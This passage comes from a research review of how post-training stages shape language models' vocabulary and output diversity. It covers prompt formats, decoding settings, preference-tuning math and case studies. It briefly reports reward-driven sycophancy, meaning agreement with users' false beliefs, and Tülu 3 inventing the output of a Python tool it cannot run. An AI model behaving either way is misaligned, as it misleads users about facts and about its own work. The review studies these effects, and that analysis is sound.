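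The same design works for a base model that can handle the template. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) tests both base and tuned models in both plain and chat formats. Every prompt ends partway through a line of structured data, just where the model must fill in a decision, so even a base model has an obvious way to answer. The study also tries 14 other formulations that vary the framing, persona, format and structure. *As a Language Model* (2026) uses the same switch between formats to study how models refer to themselves, and argues that this separates the effects of a model's weights from those of the format it is deployed in.

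### Chat markers can narrow the output

Training and format could plausibly interact, because tuned models learn to respond to the markers. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five tuned models nine tasks, once with the full template and once with the bare instruction. The bare instruction produced more varied answers in 41 of the 45 comparisons. When Llama 3 8B continued short stories from the ROCStory dataset, the average difference in meaning between two answers was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 with the bare instruction. When the researchers asked a model for a random news item 1,024 times, the items were overwhelmingly about science with the template, but also covered sport, health and politics with the bare request.

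The exact markers mattered less than the layout. Replacing the markers with meaningless strings in the same arrangement restored only a little variety, as did removing them but keeping the plain words "user" and "assistant".

To see where the effect comes from, Yun and colleagues tuned Llama 3.2 3B on Tülu 3's SFT data, once with a chat template and once without. The table shows how varied the answers were on two of the tasks.

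| Tuned with | Prompted with | Factual questions | Short stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Template | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Template | Bare instruction | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| No template | Bare instruction | 0.72 | 0.40 |

On factual questions, the model that never saw a template gave the most varied outputs, which suggests that the loss of variety depends on having learned the template. On short stories, its outputs were nearly as uniform as those of the model with the template, so much of the loss there must come from something else in the tuning. Yun and colleagues describe the two bare-instruction conditions as on a par, which hides this difference.

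Some of the extra variety may also be worse answers. The model tuned with a template solved 39% of a set of school mathematics problems with the template and 24% without it. So although bare text is a useful second condition for a tuned model, it is not a neutral one.

Prompt format does not explain every difference. *Locating Sycophancy* found that the tuned Llama 3.1, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 models were about as firm without the template as with it, and concluded that their extra firmness is in the weights. However, firmness with and without the template still differed by up to 1.4 logits, which is a fourfold change in the odds.

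Karouzos and colleagues tested another part of the format, the written reasoning that Olmo 3's Think models produce before an answer. They suppressed it by starting each reply with an empty reasoning block. Accuracy fell by 18% to 32% on mathematics and code problems, but the answers generally became no more varied. The largest gain in variety they mention was 0.046 on a story-writing task, measured on a scale where tuning had lowered the score from 0.54 to 0.20. The reasoning step therefore did not make the answers alike, although this test left the rest of the chat format in place.

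### Greedy decoding compares favourites

Decoding is the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into text. Juzek and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, because it makes the output reproducible. But greedy decoding also discards most of the information in those probabilities.

Suppose that after "These results", a base model gives "suggest" a probability of 49% and "indicate" 51%, and the tuned model gives them 51% and 49%. With greedy decoding, the base model will never produce "suggest" here and the tuned model always will, although the probability of "suggest" rose by only 2 points. If further tuning raised it from 51% to 95%, the greedy output would not change.

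Greedy decoding also distorts comparisons with human text. If people follow "These results" with "suggest" 40% of the time, more often than with any other word, a base model that has learned those proportions perfectly will still write "suggest" every time under greedy decoding. A study would then record heavy overuse even though the model's probabilities match human usage. This could explain some of the base models' excess of "suggest" in the PubMed study.

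With many prompts, the measured rate changes gradually instead of jumping from never to always, because "suggest" will be the most probable word in some contexts and not in others. But the rate is still the share of contexts in which the word ranks first, which can differ greatly from its average probability.

Greedy decoding also changes base models' behaviour more than tuned models', because tuned models already put most of their probability on a few continuations. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) reports that moving from nearly greedy settings to high temperatures typically changed tuned models' performance by less than 10%, but changed base models' by up to 31%.

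### Temperature and top-p

Sampling avoids the all-or-nothing problem, but its settings can still alter a contrast. Before each draw, the program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature setting, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged, and lower temperatures shift probability toward the likelier tokens.

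Take a choice between two words, where the base model gives the first a probability of 20% and the tuned model gives it 60%:

| Decoding | Base | Tuned | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.0 | 20% | 60% | 40 |
| Temperature 0.6 | 9% | 66% | 57 |
| Greedy | 0% | 100% | 100 |

The weights are the same in every row. A study at temperature 0.6 would report a threefold increase as a sevenfold one.

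Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches p. If p is 0.95 and one token has a probability of 96%, a second token with the other 4% is never sampled. If tuning raises the second token to 6%, the first token's 94% falls short of p, so both are kept. The sampled outputs then show a change from 0% to 6% instead of from 4% to 6%, as if tuning had introduced the token.

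Karouzos and colleagues sampled all 13 checkpoints at temperature 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, although the recommended temperature for the base model is 1.0. Using the same settings for every model keeps decoding differences from being mistaken for training differences. But a low temperature removes more variety from a broad distribution than from a narrow one, so the same settings don't affect all models equally. If each model uses its own recommended settings instead, training and decoding change together. Only sampling at temperature 1 with no cut-off draws from the distribution the weights define, though it can produce more nonsense.

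Temperature and the cutoff for unlikely tokens also interact. Hou and Tang raised the temperature by 0.5 for three models. Olmo 3.1 32B and gpt-oss-20b, which started at 1.0 and sampled from the full distribution, lost 87 and 91 points of validity. Qwen3-1.7B, which started at 0.6 with unlikely tokens cut off, lost none.

Changing the decoding settings can change the size of an effect without removing it. Shuffling how the puzzles were presented broadened the 32B model's answers by 37 points at temperature 1.0, and by 45 points at its recommended temperature of 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95.

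### Length limits and repetition bans

The PubMed study also prevented the models from repeating any sequence of four tokens, kept continuations from ending before 120 tokens, and stopped them at 200.

The repetition ban prevents loops, which base models are especially prone to under greedy decoding, but it also prevents ordinary repetition. In the study's Transformers software, the ban covers the prompt as well, so the model has to reword a phrase such as "patients with type 2 diabetes" if it appeared in the first half of the abstract, while the human author was free to repeat it. The ban probably interferes more with whichever model repeats itself more, so it may affect the base and tuned models differently.

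To enforce the minimum length, the program blocked the token that ends a text. A model that would have stopped after 80 tokens then had to write 40 more. A tuned model that had just written a concluding sentence could naturally continue with another beginning with "Furthermore" or "Additionally", and both words are near the top of the tuned models' list. A base model might instead have continued into the body of the article, which the cleaning program deleted wherever it found the heading "Introduction". The minimum could therefore have raised the tuned models' counts without raising the base models'. Nobody has tested this, but it would be easy to test by counting only the words before the point where each model would first have ended its text.

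The upper limit instead cuts off long answers. If a tuned model would have written 400 tokens, the study includes only the first half of its answer. A 50-token window near the end might then contain a human writer's conclusion but only the middle of the model's argument, so fixed windows don't ensure that the passages being compared serve the same purpose.

Dropping short continuations can also bias a comparison, because prompts on which one model tends to be brief are removed for every model. This was probably a minor problem in the PubMed study, which kept around 40,000 of its 42,000 prompts.

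A formula meant to correct for length also needs checking. Karouzos and colleagues divide the number of different words or phrases in a set of answers by the number expected if each token were drawn at random from the vocabulary, with every token equally likely. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the expected number for 1,000 tokens is 995, so the formula divides by almost the length itself. Real text repeats common words far more than random draws would, and longer text repeats them more. A model that rambles can therefore still score as less varied than one that stops on time. Karouzos and colleagues checked length separately and found that it does not explain how the models rank in diversity.

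### Cleaning by another language model

Raw outputs contain commentary that should be excluded from a vocabulary study, such as "Certainly, here is the continuation". Juzek and Ward used GPT-4o to remove it, and the model could return an empty text if it found only commentary. Juzek and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini stricter instructions to delete without rewriting, and cleaned the human texts the same way. Ming and colleagues describe the same procedure, but name GPT-4o-mini as the cleaner and acknowledge that it could introduce subtle artefacts.

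The same deletion rules can still affect the texts unequally. Deleting prefaces mostly changes the tuned models' output, while deleting repeated sentences probably changes the base models' more. Both deletions remove real behaviour, which is reasonable for studying which words the models use within an abstract, but the result then doesn't describe their full answers.

Rewriting would be worse than deletion because it could add words that the cleaner tends to use. If the cleaner added "additionally" to smooth a broken sentence, the study would attribute the word to the wrong model. A simple program can check for this by confirming that every word of the cleaned text occurs in the original in the same order. This check doesn't detect excessive deletion, so a study should also repeat the main comparison on the uncleaned text.

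### A design to follow

For a comparison of two neighbouring checkpoints, these precautions amount to the following procedure:

1. Save the exact text that each checkpoint receives after its template has added everything, and compare the two versions. This would have revealed the changed message in Olmo 3. It also catches smaller changes, such as the current date, which the gpt-oss template inserts.
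2. Run both checkpoints with both system messages. If one of them is a base model, run both on bare text and in the template, and add a few-shot version for the base model. Decide in advance what share of valid answers a condition needs for inclusion.
3. Write several versions of each request, so that the result doesn't depend on one phrasing.
4. Sample at temperature 1 with no cut-off, then repeat at one lower temperature with top-p and at each model's recommended settings. Avoid repetition bans and minimum lengths, set a generous upper limit, and report how many answers reached it.
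5. Count words in raw and cleaned text, both per token and within a fixed number of opening tokens.
6. Report the contrast for every combination, with a confidence interval from resampling whole prompts.

Two checkpoints, two system messages and three decoding settings make 12 runs. With 1,000 prompts and 16 answers to each, that is 192,000 answers.

If a word's contrast is between +3 and +5 points in every combination, the change in weights is the likely source. If it is +6 when each checkpoint uses its own message but close to zero whenever both use the same one, the likely source is the difference in messages. If it is +5 with one message and −2 with the other, the study should report the two results separately, because the average of +1.5 describes neither. The researchers should choose which combination will be the main result before they start.

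## Which stage of post-training made the change?

A few open model lines come with a checkpoint for every stage, so researchers can measure a habit at each stage and see where it changes. Studies that have done this find that both SFT and preference tuning affect how a model writes. Their results differ on which stage has the larger effect, sometimes for the same model.

### "Not X, but Y" in Mandarin

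Many readers regard "it's not X, it's Y" as a sign of chatbot writing, and Chinese readers complain about the equivalent *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y"). *Not X, but When* counted the Chinese construction in five commercial models' answers to 1,061 Chinese prompts. The rates ranged from 2.4 uses per 10,000 Chinese characters for GLM to 8.7 for DeepSeek. The rate in a collection of human writing was 0.94, so the models used the construction 2.5 to 9.2 times as often. However, the human texts answered different prompts. They also contained the construction only 38 times, so chance alone could have moved the human rate by about a third.

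The researchers also checked whether each use had a purpose. "The bottleneck is not the CPU, but the disk" is helpful if the user has just upgraded the CPU and it didn't help, but pointless if nobody has mentioned the CPU. Of 307 uses by the models, 52.8% were correct but unneeded, and 1.3% were wrong. In human writing, 11 of 33 uses were unneeded.

To find where the habit arises, the researchers gave the same prompts to 12 open checkpoints with about 7 to 8 billion weights each. The table shows how much the number of uses per 10,000 characters changed at each stage.

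| Family | Base to SFT | SFT to DPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | +0.015 | no checkpoint |
| MiMo | +0.131 | no checkpoint |
| InternLM2 | +0.165 | no checkpoint |
| Tülu 3 | +0.019 | +0.154 |
| OLMo 2 | +0.077 | +0.124 |

The rate rose all seven times. If rises and falls were equally likely, the chance of this would be 1 in 128. But some of the rises are tiny. If answers averaged 1,000 characters, the SFT increases in DeepSeekMath and Tülu 3 would each amount to about two extra uses in more than a thousand answers, compared with about 16 for DPO in Tülu 3. (The study gives four groups of prompts equal weight, so the real counts would differ somewhat.)

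Two of the larger SFT increases are also doubtful. In OLMo 2, the increase becomes a decrease when answers that hit the length limit are excluded, probably because base models often ramble until they reach the limit and the extra text lowers their rate per character. In MiMo, much of the rate comes from concentrated repetition of the construction. InternLM2 is therefore the clearest case of an increase at SFT.

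The English word lists came from comparing only base and finished models, and the Mandarin results are a reason not to assume that SFT contributes nothing to them. The Mandarin results also suggest that DPO contributes more than SFT where both can be measured, with an increase about eight times that of SFT in Tülu 3 and 1.6 times in OLMo 2.

But neither stage explains the commercial models' overuse. Ten of the 12 open checkpoints used the construction fewer than 0.5 times per 10,000 Chinese characters, about half the human rate, and the highest rate was 1.41. In most of these families, tuning brought the models closer to the human rate but left them below it. The open recipes may lack whatever produced rates of 2.4 to 8.7 in the commercial models. OLMo 2 is also an unusual model to test in Chinese because its developers did not train it for multilingual tasks and tried removing all multilingual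 data from SFT, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious*.

### Did preference training reward the construction?

If DPO taught the models to write "not X, but Y", the preferred answers in its training data should contain the construction more often than the rejected ones. They do, by 14.7% in Tülu 3's data and 26.5% in OLMo 2's. But those percentages come from very small counts:

| Preference data | Pairs | Preferred answers with the construction | Rejected answers with it |
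|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 271,958 | 86 | 75 |
| OLMo 2 | 376,910 | 253 | 200 |

If the construction were equally likely in both kinds of answer and the answers were independent, a split at least as uneven as 86 to 75 would occur more than 40% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 253 to 200 would occur about 1.5% of the time. The agreement between the two datasets adds little evidence, because they share most of their prompts.

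Even in OLMo 2's data, the preferred answers may contain the construction more often only because they are longer or contain more Chinese. When the researchers adjusted for answer length and the share of Chinese text, the odds ratios were 0.95 for Tülu 3 and 1.04 for OLMo 2, and both confidence intervals included 1. In Tülu 3's data, a single preferred answer accounts for 41 of the 145 uses. The preference data are therefore consistent with the rise at DPO but do little to explain it.

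The researchers also tested five reward models, the scoring models used in RLHF. They compared original answers with versions edited to say "Y, not X", keeping only pairs with identical scores for general quality. Excluding ties, three reward models scored the original higher in 73% to 78% of comparisons, a fourth in 55%, and the fifth in 36%. When the edit removed the rejected alternative, leaving just "Y", all five scored the original higher in 53% to 69% of cases. Some of that could be a preference for longer text.

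These scores have little bearing on Tülu 3 or OLMo 2, because DPO doesn't use a separate reward model. They are more relevant to developers who use one, or who have a language model choose the better answer. As judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both tended to prefer the original, about equally strongly whether or not the context called for "not X, but Y". Training on such judgements could make a model use the construction more often without teaching it when the construction is useful.

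### One model, different answers

Several groups have measured how tuning reduces the diversity of a model's outputs. For OLMo 2 7B, they disagree about which stage matters most.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* measured the branching factor, which is the effective number of tokens a model chooses among at each step. A model that divides its probability evenly among four tokens has a branching factor of four. This measure is the basis for the earlier finding that SFT narrowed OLMo 2's stories more at 7B, while DPO narrowed them more at 13B.

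In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) also studied stories but concluded that DPO matters most in the 7B model. For each of 53 writing prompts, they gave the checkpoints the openings of 50 human stories to continue. To calculate recall, one of their measures, they represented every story as a point in a space of meanings and found the share of human stories that lay close to the generated ones. Recall fell much more at DPO than at SFT, and RLVR had little effect. The comparison may even exaggerate the effect of SFT, because only the tuned models received a chat template, which they found reduces diversity by itself.

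*I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) tested how hard it is for a separate base model to predict one answer given nine others to the same prompt. If the answers are similar, the last one should be easy to predict. The paper's diversity score, which also penalises incoherent text, fell at every post-training stage of OLMo 2 7B, including RLVR.

All three results can be correct, because a model's answers can become more alike in several ways. Suppose that SFT makes a model much surer of its wording while its plots remain varied. The branching factor will drop sharply, but recall may barely change. If DPO then makes most of the stories follow the same few plots, recall will drop sharply even if the wording remains just as open. Karouzos and colleagues found a striking split of this kind in Olmo 3. Between the base model and the finished reasoning model, variety of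 wording on a story task rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. (Text length distorts the wording measure, but the two clearly moved in opposite directions.)

It is also hard to tell from the difference between OLMo 2's 7B and 13B models whether preference tuning matters more in larger models, because the two DPO stages used different data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports that each model size had its own preference dataset, part of which came from development versions of that model.

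### Is it the stage or the data?

Karouzos and colleagues studied 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints, which allow a closer look at the role of training data. The reasoning branch (Think) and the chat branch (Instruct) both go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, but with different training examples. Think's SFT answers come from two teacher models, while Instruct's come from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

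In the Think branch, SFT removed 62% of the base model's diversity of meaning, leaving 38%. Instruct's own SFT stage started from that checkpoint and raised diversity to 62% of the base level. SFT can therefore make answers more alike or more varied, depending on the examples and the model being trained.

DPO removed 23 points of diversity from Instruct but only 4 from Think. Karouzos and colleagues explain that Think had little diversity left to lose. That can't be the whole explanation if DPO removes a fixed proportion of the remaining diversity. It removed 37% of Instruct's (23 of 62 points), and the same proportion of Think's would have been 14 points. Either DPO has less effect on a model whose answers are already very similar to each other, as the paper suggests, or the difference in preference data also mattered. Only Instruct's data included multi-turn conversations and pairs judged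 by GPT models.

The effect of reinforcement learning on diversity also varied. The RL-Zero models, which skip SFT and DPO, kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average. Those rewarded for following instructions kept 99%, and those rewarded for working code kept 88%. But in Instruct, reinforcement learning after DPO reduced the diversity of answers to school mathematics problems by 37% of the base model's level.

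Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the training data determines when and how sharply diversity falls, but not how low it ends up, since both branches finish at a similar level. The evidence for the first claim is good but not conclusive. No two runs start from the same checkpoint and differ only in their SFT data, so the effect of the data can't be separated from that of the starting point. The evidence for the second claim is weaker. Instruct descends from Think's SFT checkpoint, and its DPO stage drew on the same pool of prompts, so the two branches are not independent examples of models reaching a similar level of diversity.

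Some of the diversity was also lost because the models made fewer mistakes, which is an improvement. A model that answers a problem in 16 different ways, most of them wrong, is more diverse than one that always gets it right. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only correct answers. On an instruction-following test, 83% of the fall in diversity remained. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% remained, so nearly all of the fall there came from eliminating errors.

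### Tracing habits to the fine-tuning data

Measurements at each checkpoint show when a habit appeared, but not which training examples caused it. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for the examples behind some odd habits of Tülu 3, whose training data are public. They argue that developers assemble the data from separate datasets, or chunks, each with its own purpose, and that the model also learns accidental patterns in them.

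Tülu 3 sometimes responds to very formally worded questions with computer code, even when the questions have nothing to do with programming. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in its SFT data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset. The model seems to have learned to respond to elaborate vocabulary with code.

Murray and colleagues found such patterns with a tool that works backwards from a bad answer. A language model first describes every training prompt and every training answer in ten short phrases, such as "uses formal vocabulary" or "provides code examples". The tool then finds the 1,000 descriptions of training answers that best match the fault and counts the kinds of prompt paired with them. For the unwanted code, 831 of the 1,000 matches were paired with formal, elaborate prompts.

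Such a match is only a correlation, so the researchers also retrained models on altered data. Tülu 3 tends to end two-part mathematics solutions with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that appears in over 100,000 of its training examples. Models trained without the phrase never used it. About 250 other examples taught Tülu 3 to reject false claims about inventions, such as the idea that James Watt invented the airplane. The model then also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing those examples, or adding examples that confirmed true claims, made such denials less common.

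Murray and colleagues followed habits through the later stages by measuring how strongly each checkpoint reacted to a trigger. For example, Tülu 3 gives unusually short answers in Malay, so they asked short questions in English and in Malay, and subtracted the share of short answers in English from the share in Malay. This difference is a better measure than the share in Malay alone because it wouldn't change if a stage shortened all answers equally.

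They report this measure for three habits in the 8B model after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR. The habits sometimes grew stronger and sometimes weaker, in ways the researchers couldn't predict, but they generally didn't disappear. This rules out the idea that later stages simply erase unintended habits from earlier stages, though three habits are too few to establish how often DPO strengthens what SFT taught.

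A stage that rewards correct answers can still leave a harmful habit in place. One of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets often pairs questions in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, with answers that use a Python tool for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run the tool, so it sometimes invents the output. Adding LaTeX to ordinary mathematics questions increased its use of the tool by 50% and lowered its accuracy. The effect remained after RLVR, which included training on mathematics problems with checkable answers.

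### Why stages don't have fixed shares

Contrasts measured in the same units add up to the total change, but percentages often don't. Even a correct sum doesn't show that a split, such as 70% of a habit from SFT and 30% from DPO, would hold in another model.

Percentage drops from successive stages can't be added, because each is measured from a different starting value. *Beyond Surface Alignment* also measured a separate set of checkpoints from the RLHFlow project, where the branching factor fell from 4.05 to 2.35 at SFT (42%) and then to 2.17 at DPO (8%). The total drop is 46%, not 50%, because the 8% applies to a smaller number. Log ratios can be added across stages, as they can for word rates.

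The same ambiguity affects the OLMo 2 7B figures, which are 42.3% for SFT and 20.5% for DPO. Together, the two stages removed 62.8% of the base model's branching factor if DPO's figure is a percentage of the base model's value, or 54.1% if it is a percentage of what remained after SFT. Under either reading, SFT had the larger effect at 7B and DPO had the larger effect at 13B, but the size of the gap between the stages depends on the reading.

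A deeper problem is that the change measured at each stage depends partly on the order of training, because each stage acts on the model the previous one left. Suppose a base model uses some phrase in 10% of its answers, either SFT or DPO alone would raise this to 50%, and both together, in either order, would raise it to 60%. SFT adds 40 of the 50 points (80% of the increase) if it comes first, but only 10 points (20%) if it comes after DPO.

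Earlier stages can also supply data for later ones. Some of OLMo 2's preference pairs contain answers from development versions of its own SFT model, so a word that SFT made common would probably appear in those pairs too. If DPO then made the word even more common, removing it from the SFT data might prevent both increases, even though the second would appear in the contrasts as an effect of DPO.

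Olmo 3 Instruct branches off after Think's SFT stage, so the sum of changes from the base model to Instruct has to include that stage. Because both branches share it, it can't explain a difference between them. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fitted a mathematical model of risky choice to the decisions of all six tuned Olmo 3 checkpoints. With explicitly described gambles, one parameter of the fitted model was 1.27 to 1.33 throughout the Think branch but 0.88 throughout the Instruct branch. This difference must have come from Instruct's own SFT stage, where the parameter fell from 1.27 to 0.88.

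### Habits that the base model already had

A contrast between a base model and its SFT checkpoint measures only what SFT added. If the base model already had part of a habit, the contrast will miss that part.

A base model may also have a habit that ordinary prompts don't reveal. *Beyond Surface Alignment* had the base version of Llama 3 70B write answers, but a much smaller tuned model supplied one word whenever the base model's prediction of the next token was uncertain. These words, most of them near the beginning of an answer, lowered the base model's branching factor to a level typical of tuned models. The base model could evidently already write in this narrower way after a few typical assistant words. In such cases, tuning may mostly change how often a model starts writing like an assistant, rather than teach it a new style.

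*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* gives a similar reason for caution about abilities. At least some of the information OLMo 2 7B needed to recall the right answer was present before SFT, the stage at which its recall failures dropped sharply, as described earlier. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity could identify the right answer with 79% accuracy in the base model and 95% after SFT. The drop in failures alone therefore doesn't show that SFT taught the model to remember.

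The instruction data in Olmo 3's mid-training makes the boundary between base and tuned models even less clear. For example, a word might occur twice per 10,000 words before mid-training, four times after it and five times after SFT. Comparing outputs before and after SFT would show an increase of only 1. But if the instruction data caused the earlier increase, training on example answers added 3 in total, and two thirds of that increase was already present in the "base" model.

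Chatbot text on the web can hide a habit in the same way. If a base model has already picked up "delve" from such text, tuning may produce little or no increase. Peeperkorn and colleagues remark that data without any text from language models has become hard to find, and they chose a collection of stories from before such models were widely used. Developers who train on recent web pages have the same difficulty on a far larger scale.

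Earlier checkpoints can help separate these cases. The OLMo 2 developers published checkpoints from during pretraining, and *Decodable In-Context State* used up to 17 of them for a single model. Comparing a word's frequency before and after mid-training would show whether that stage changed it. One could check for the effect of chatbot text by comparing base models trained on web pages collected before and after ChatGPT appeared, although such models usually differ in many other ways.

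For a habit that seems to come from SFT, the retraining experiment with "I hope it is correct" is more decisive than a comparison of released checkpoints. Murray and colleagues started every model from the same base, and the models that never saw the phrase during SFT never produced it. Pretraining alone was therefore not enough to cause the habit, which they could not have established from the released checkpoints.

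## When does a difference between checkpoints show a cause?

Murray and colleagues could trace "I hope it is correct" to the fine-tuning data because the phrase was so common there. A habit that comes from preference tuning may be much harder to see in the data. If raters choose answers with a certain word only slightly more often than answers without it, someone reading the data would probably not notice, but training can still turn that slight preference into a large change in what the model writes.

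### How a slight preference can grow

Take a single prompt. Let π_ref(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y before preference tuning, and let a reward r(y) score each answer. Training looks for new probabilities π(y) that earn a high average reward, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, or reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from this objective, which for one prompt means maximising:

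Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones, and β sets how heavily it counts. Since r(y) equals β ln exp(r(y)/β), the two sums merge into one:

−β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The products π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1, but dividing each of them by their total, Z, gives a proper distribution, π*. The expression then equals β ln Z minus β times the divergence of π from π*. Training cannot change Z, and a divergence is never below zero, so the maximum comes when π is the same as π*:

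π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

For any two answers A and B, Z cancels, so the new odds of A over B are the old odds times exp((r(A) − r(B))/β). DPO aims at the same distribution without a separate reward model, because it treats β ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] as the reward.

The rewards come from comparisons, usually by assuming the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of A beating B equal r(A) − r(B). If A wins 52.4% of the time, the reward gap is ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.096. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.96), or about 2.6. The table shows the effect on an answer type that starts at 50% or at 10%.

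| β | Odds multiplied by | From 50% to | From 10% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 52% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 55% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 72% | 23% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 87% | 43% |

At β = 1, a model that starts at 50% ends up with the same split as the raters. Below 1, training exaggerates their preference.

This toy calculation assumes that every comparison has the same gap, the reward captures the raters' choices perfectly, training reaches the exact optimum, and the model can represent any distribution. Values of β are also hard to compare between recipes. Blank and colleagues set β to 5, which in this formula would raise the odds by only 2%. But Tülu 3's version of DPO, for example, divides each answer's log-probability by its length, so for a 300-token answer a β of 5 works like a β of about 0.017.

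*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) applies the formula to agreement with mistaken users. (Its β is the inverse of the one used here.) Under the formula, the change depends on the starting model. If that model almost never or almost always agrees with mistaken users, there is little room for the reward to change how often the model agrees.

They also show why an average win rate can mislead. Suppose agreeing answers win 60% of the time in nine of ten comparisons and 1% in the tenth. The average win rate is 54%, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, so weak optimisation would make agreement rarer. The effect of strong optimisation depends instead on the best-scoring answers. If one agreeing answer in ten has a reward of 1 and the others 0, while every correcting answer has 0.2, training makes agreement slightly rarer at β = 1 and far more common at β =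 0.1.

To test the direction of the effect, Shapira and colleagues collected 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many prompts in which a user held a false belief, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The researchers then drew several new answers from an SFT model and kept the one with the highest reward. As they drew more answers, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less often on the others. The experiment trained no model, and selecting by reward nearly guarantees this result, but it does show that reward gaps measured on one model's answers carry over to another's.

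### Do people prefer the flagged words?

The figure of 52.4% comes from an experiment in which Juzek and Ward imitated the work of preference raters. They had GPT-4o reduce 50 PubMed abstracts to keywords, and had the tuned Llama 3.2 write 500 new abstracts from each set. They kept only texts of 90 to 110 words, and discarded any that contained one of 21 notorious words such as "realm", because readers had begun to react against "delve". This left 8,710 texts.

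The researchers scored each text by adding up its words' percentage increases from base to tuned model and dividing the sum by 1,000. For each original abstract, they paired the highest-scoring text with the lowest-scoring one, then used the 30 pairs with the widest score gaps and similar lengths. The high-scoring texts averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring texts averaged 1.7.

They recruited 400 participants from countries in the Global South, where technology companies often hire raters, and asked each to choose the better text in 20 of the pairs. They excluded 187 people for leaving early, failing attention checks or answering too fast to have read the texts. In the remaining 4,039 ratings, participants chose the text with more of the flagged words 52.4% of the time.

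Juzek and Ward call this highly significant, based on a chi-square test with a p-value of about 0.002. But that test treats all the ratings as independent, although each remaining participant gave about 19 of them and each pair received about 135. Their second analysis, a mixed model, allows for differences between people and between pairs, but its z of 33.2 tests whether the rate differs from zero, when the question is whether it differs from 50%. The same figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split. The 95% interval runs from about 49% to 56%. In the toy calculation at β = 0.1, the ends of that interval would multiply the odds by about 0.8 and 9.

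The result for "nuanced" is the opposite. When the high-scoring text contained the word, that text won only 46.6% of the time, against 54.5% in the remaining pairs. At β = 0.1, a win rate of 46.6% would cut the odds to about a quarter, yet "nuanced" rose more steeply than any other word in Llama's output. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out to participants and put them off, but they had not planned this comparison and ask for more data. If they are right, raters who had never heard of "AI words" might have chosen differently, and the experiment can't show what those raters would have preferred.

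The scoring may have added to the problem. A single "nuanced" adds 8.3 points, more than the average high-scoring text's total, so choosing the pairs with the widest score gaps favoured those that differed by this one word. The 8.3 figure is probably based on a single occurrence in the base model's text.

The experiment makes it plausible that people who resemble preference raters slightly prefer such vocabulary. It doesn't show that Llama's own raters had that preference, or that Meta's preference data rewarded these words. Juzek and Ward also acknowledge that the two texts in a pair differed in more than the flagged words. A better test would change one word in otherwise identical texts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference rate of 52.4%, it would need about 3,400 independent ratings, and more if each person gave several.

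### A reward for goblins

In the goblin case described earlier, OpenAI had the reward itself, which outside researchers lack. Its staff noticed the rise in mentions of goblins (and a 52% rise in mentions of gremlins) after GPT-5.1 launched, but the link to the Nerdy personality emerged only some months later, with GPT-5.4. Based on the shares given earlier, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses did.

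That concentration alone doesn't show that training was the cause. The Nerdy system prompt included instructions to be playful and to acknowledge the world's strangeness, and people who choose such a personality may ask odder questions. The staff's finding that the Nerdy reward usually favoured outputs with creatures is stronger evidence, because they compared answers to the same task.

Comparing within a task removes differences in topic, but an output that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too. The reward may have been higher because of the playfulness rather than the goblin. Editing the goblin out of an answer and scoring both versions would show whether the goblin itself affects the score, much as the reward-model tests did for "not X, but Y".

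The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but the model also mentioned goblins without that prompt. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. The formula for π* can't explain this, because it treats every prompt separately. In a real network, the same weights produce the answers to all prompts, so a reward given in one setting can change behaviour in another.

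Goblins also spread through reused outputs. Training favoured some answers with goblins, the model produced more of them, and developers used model outputs as examples for later fine-tuning. The staff found goblins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality but mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did.

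The account is coherent and rests on more than a before-and-after comparison, but it lacks a run of the same training without the Nerdy reward. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data, so even if goblins disappear from later models, nobody will be able to tell which change mattered most. Mentions of goblins fell in GPT-5.4 when OpenAI retired the personality in March, but the model had already been trained, so the drop shows only where the mentions were concentrated.

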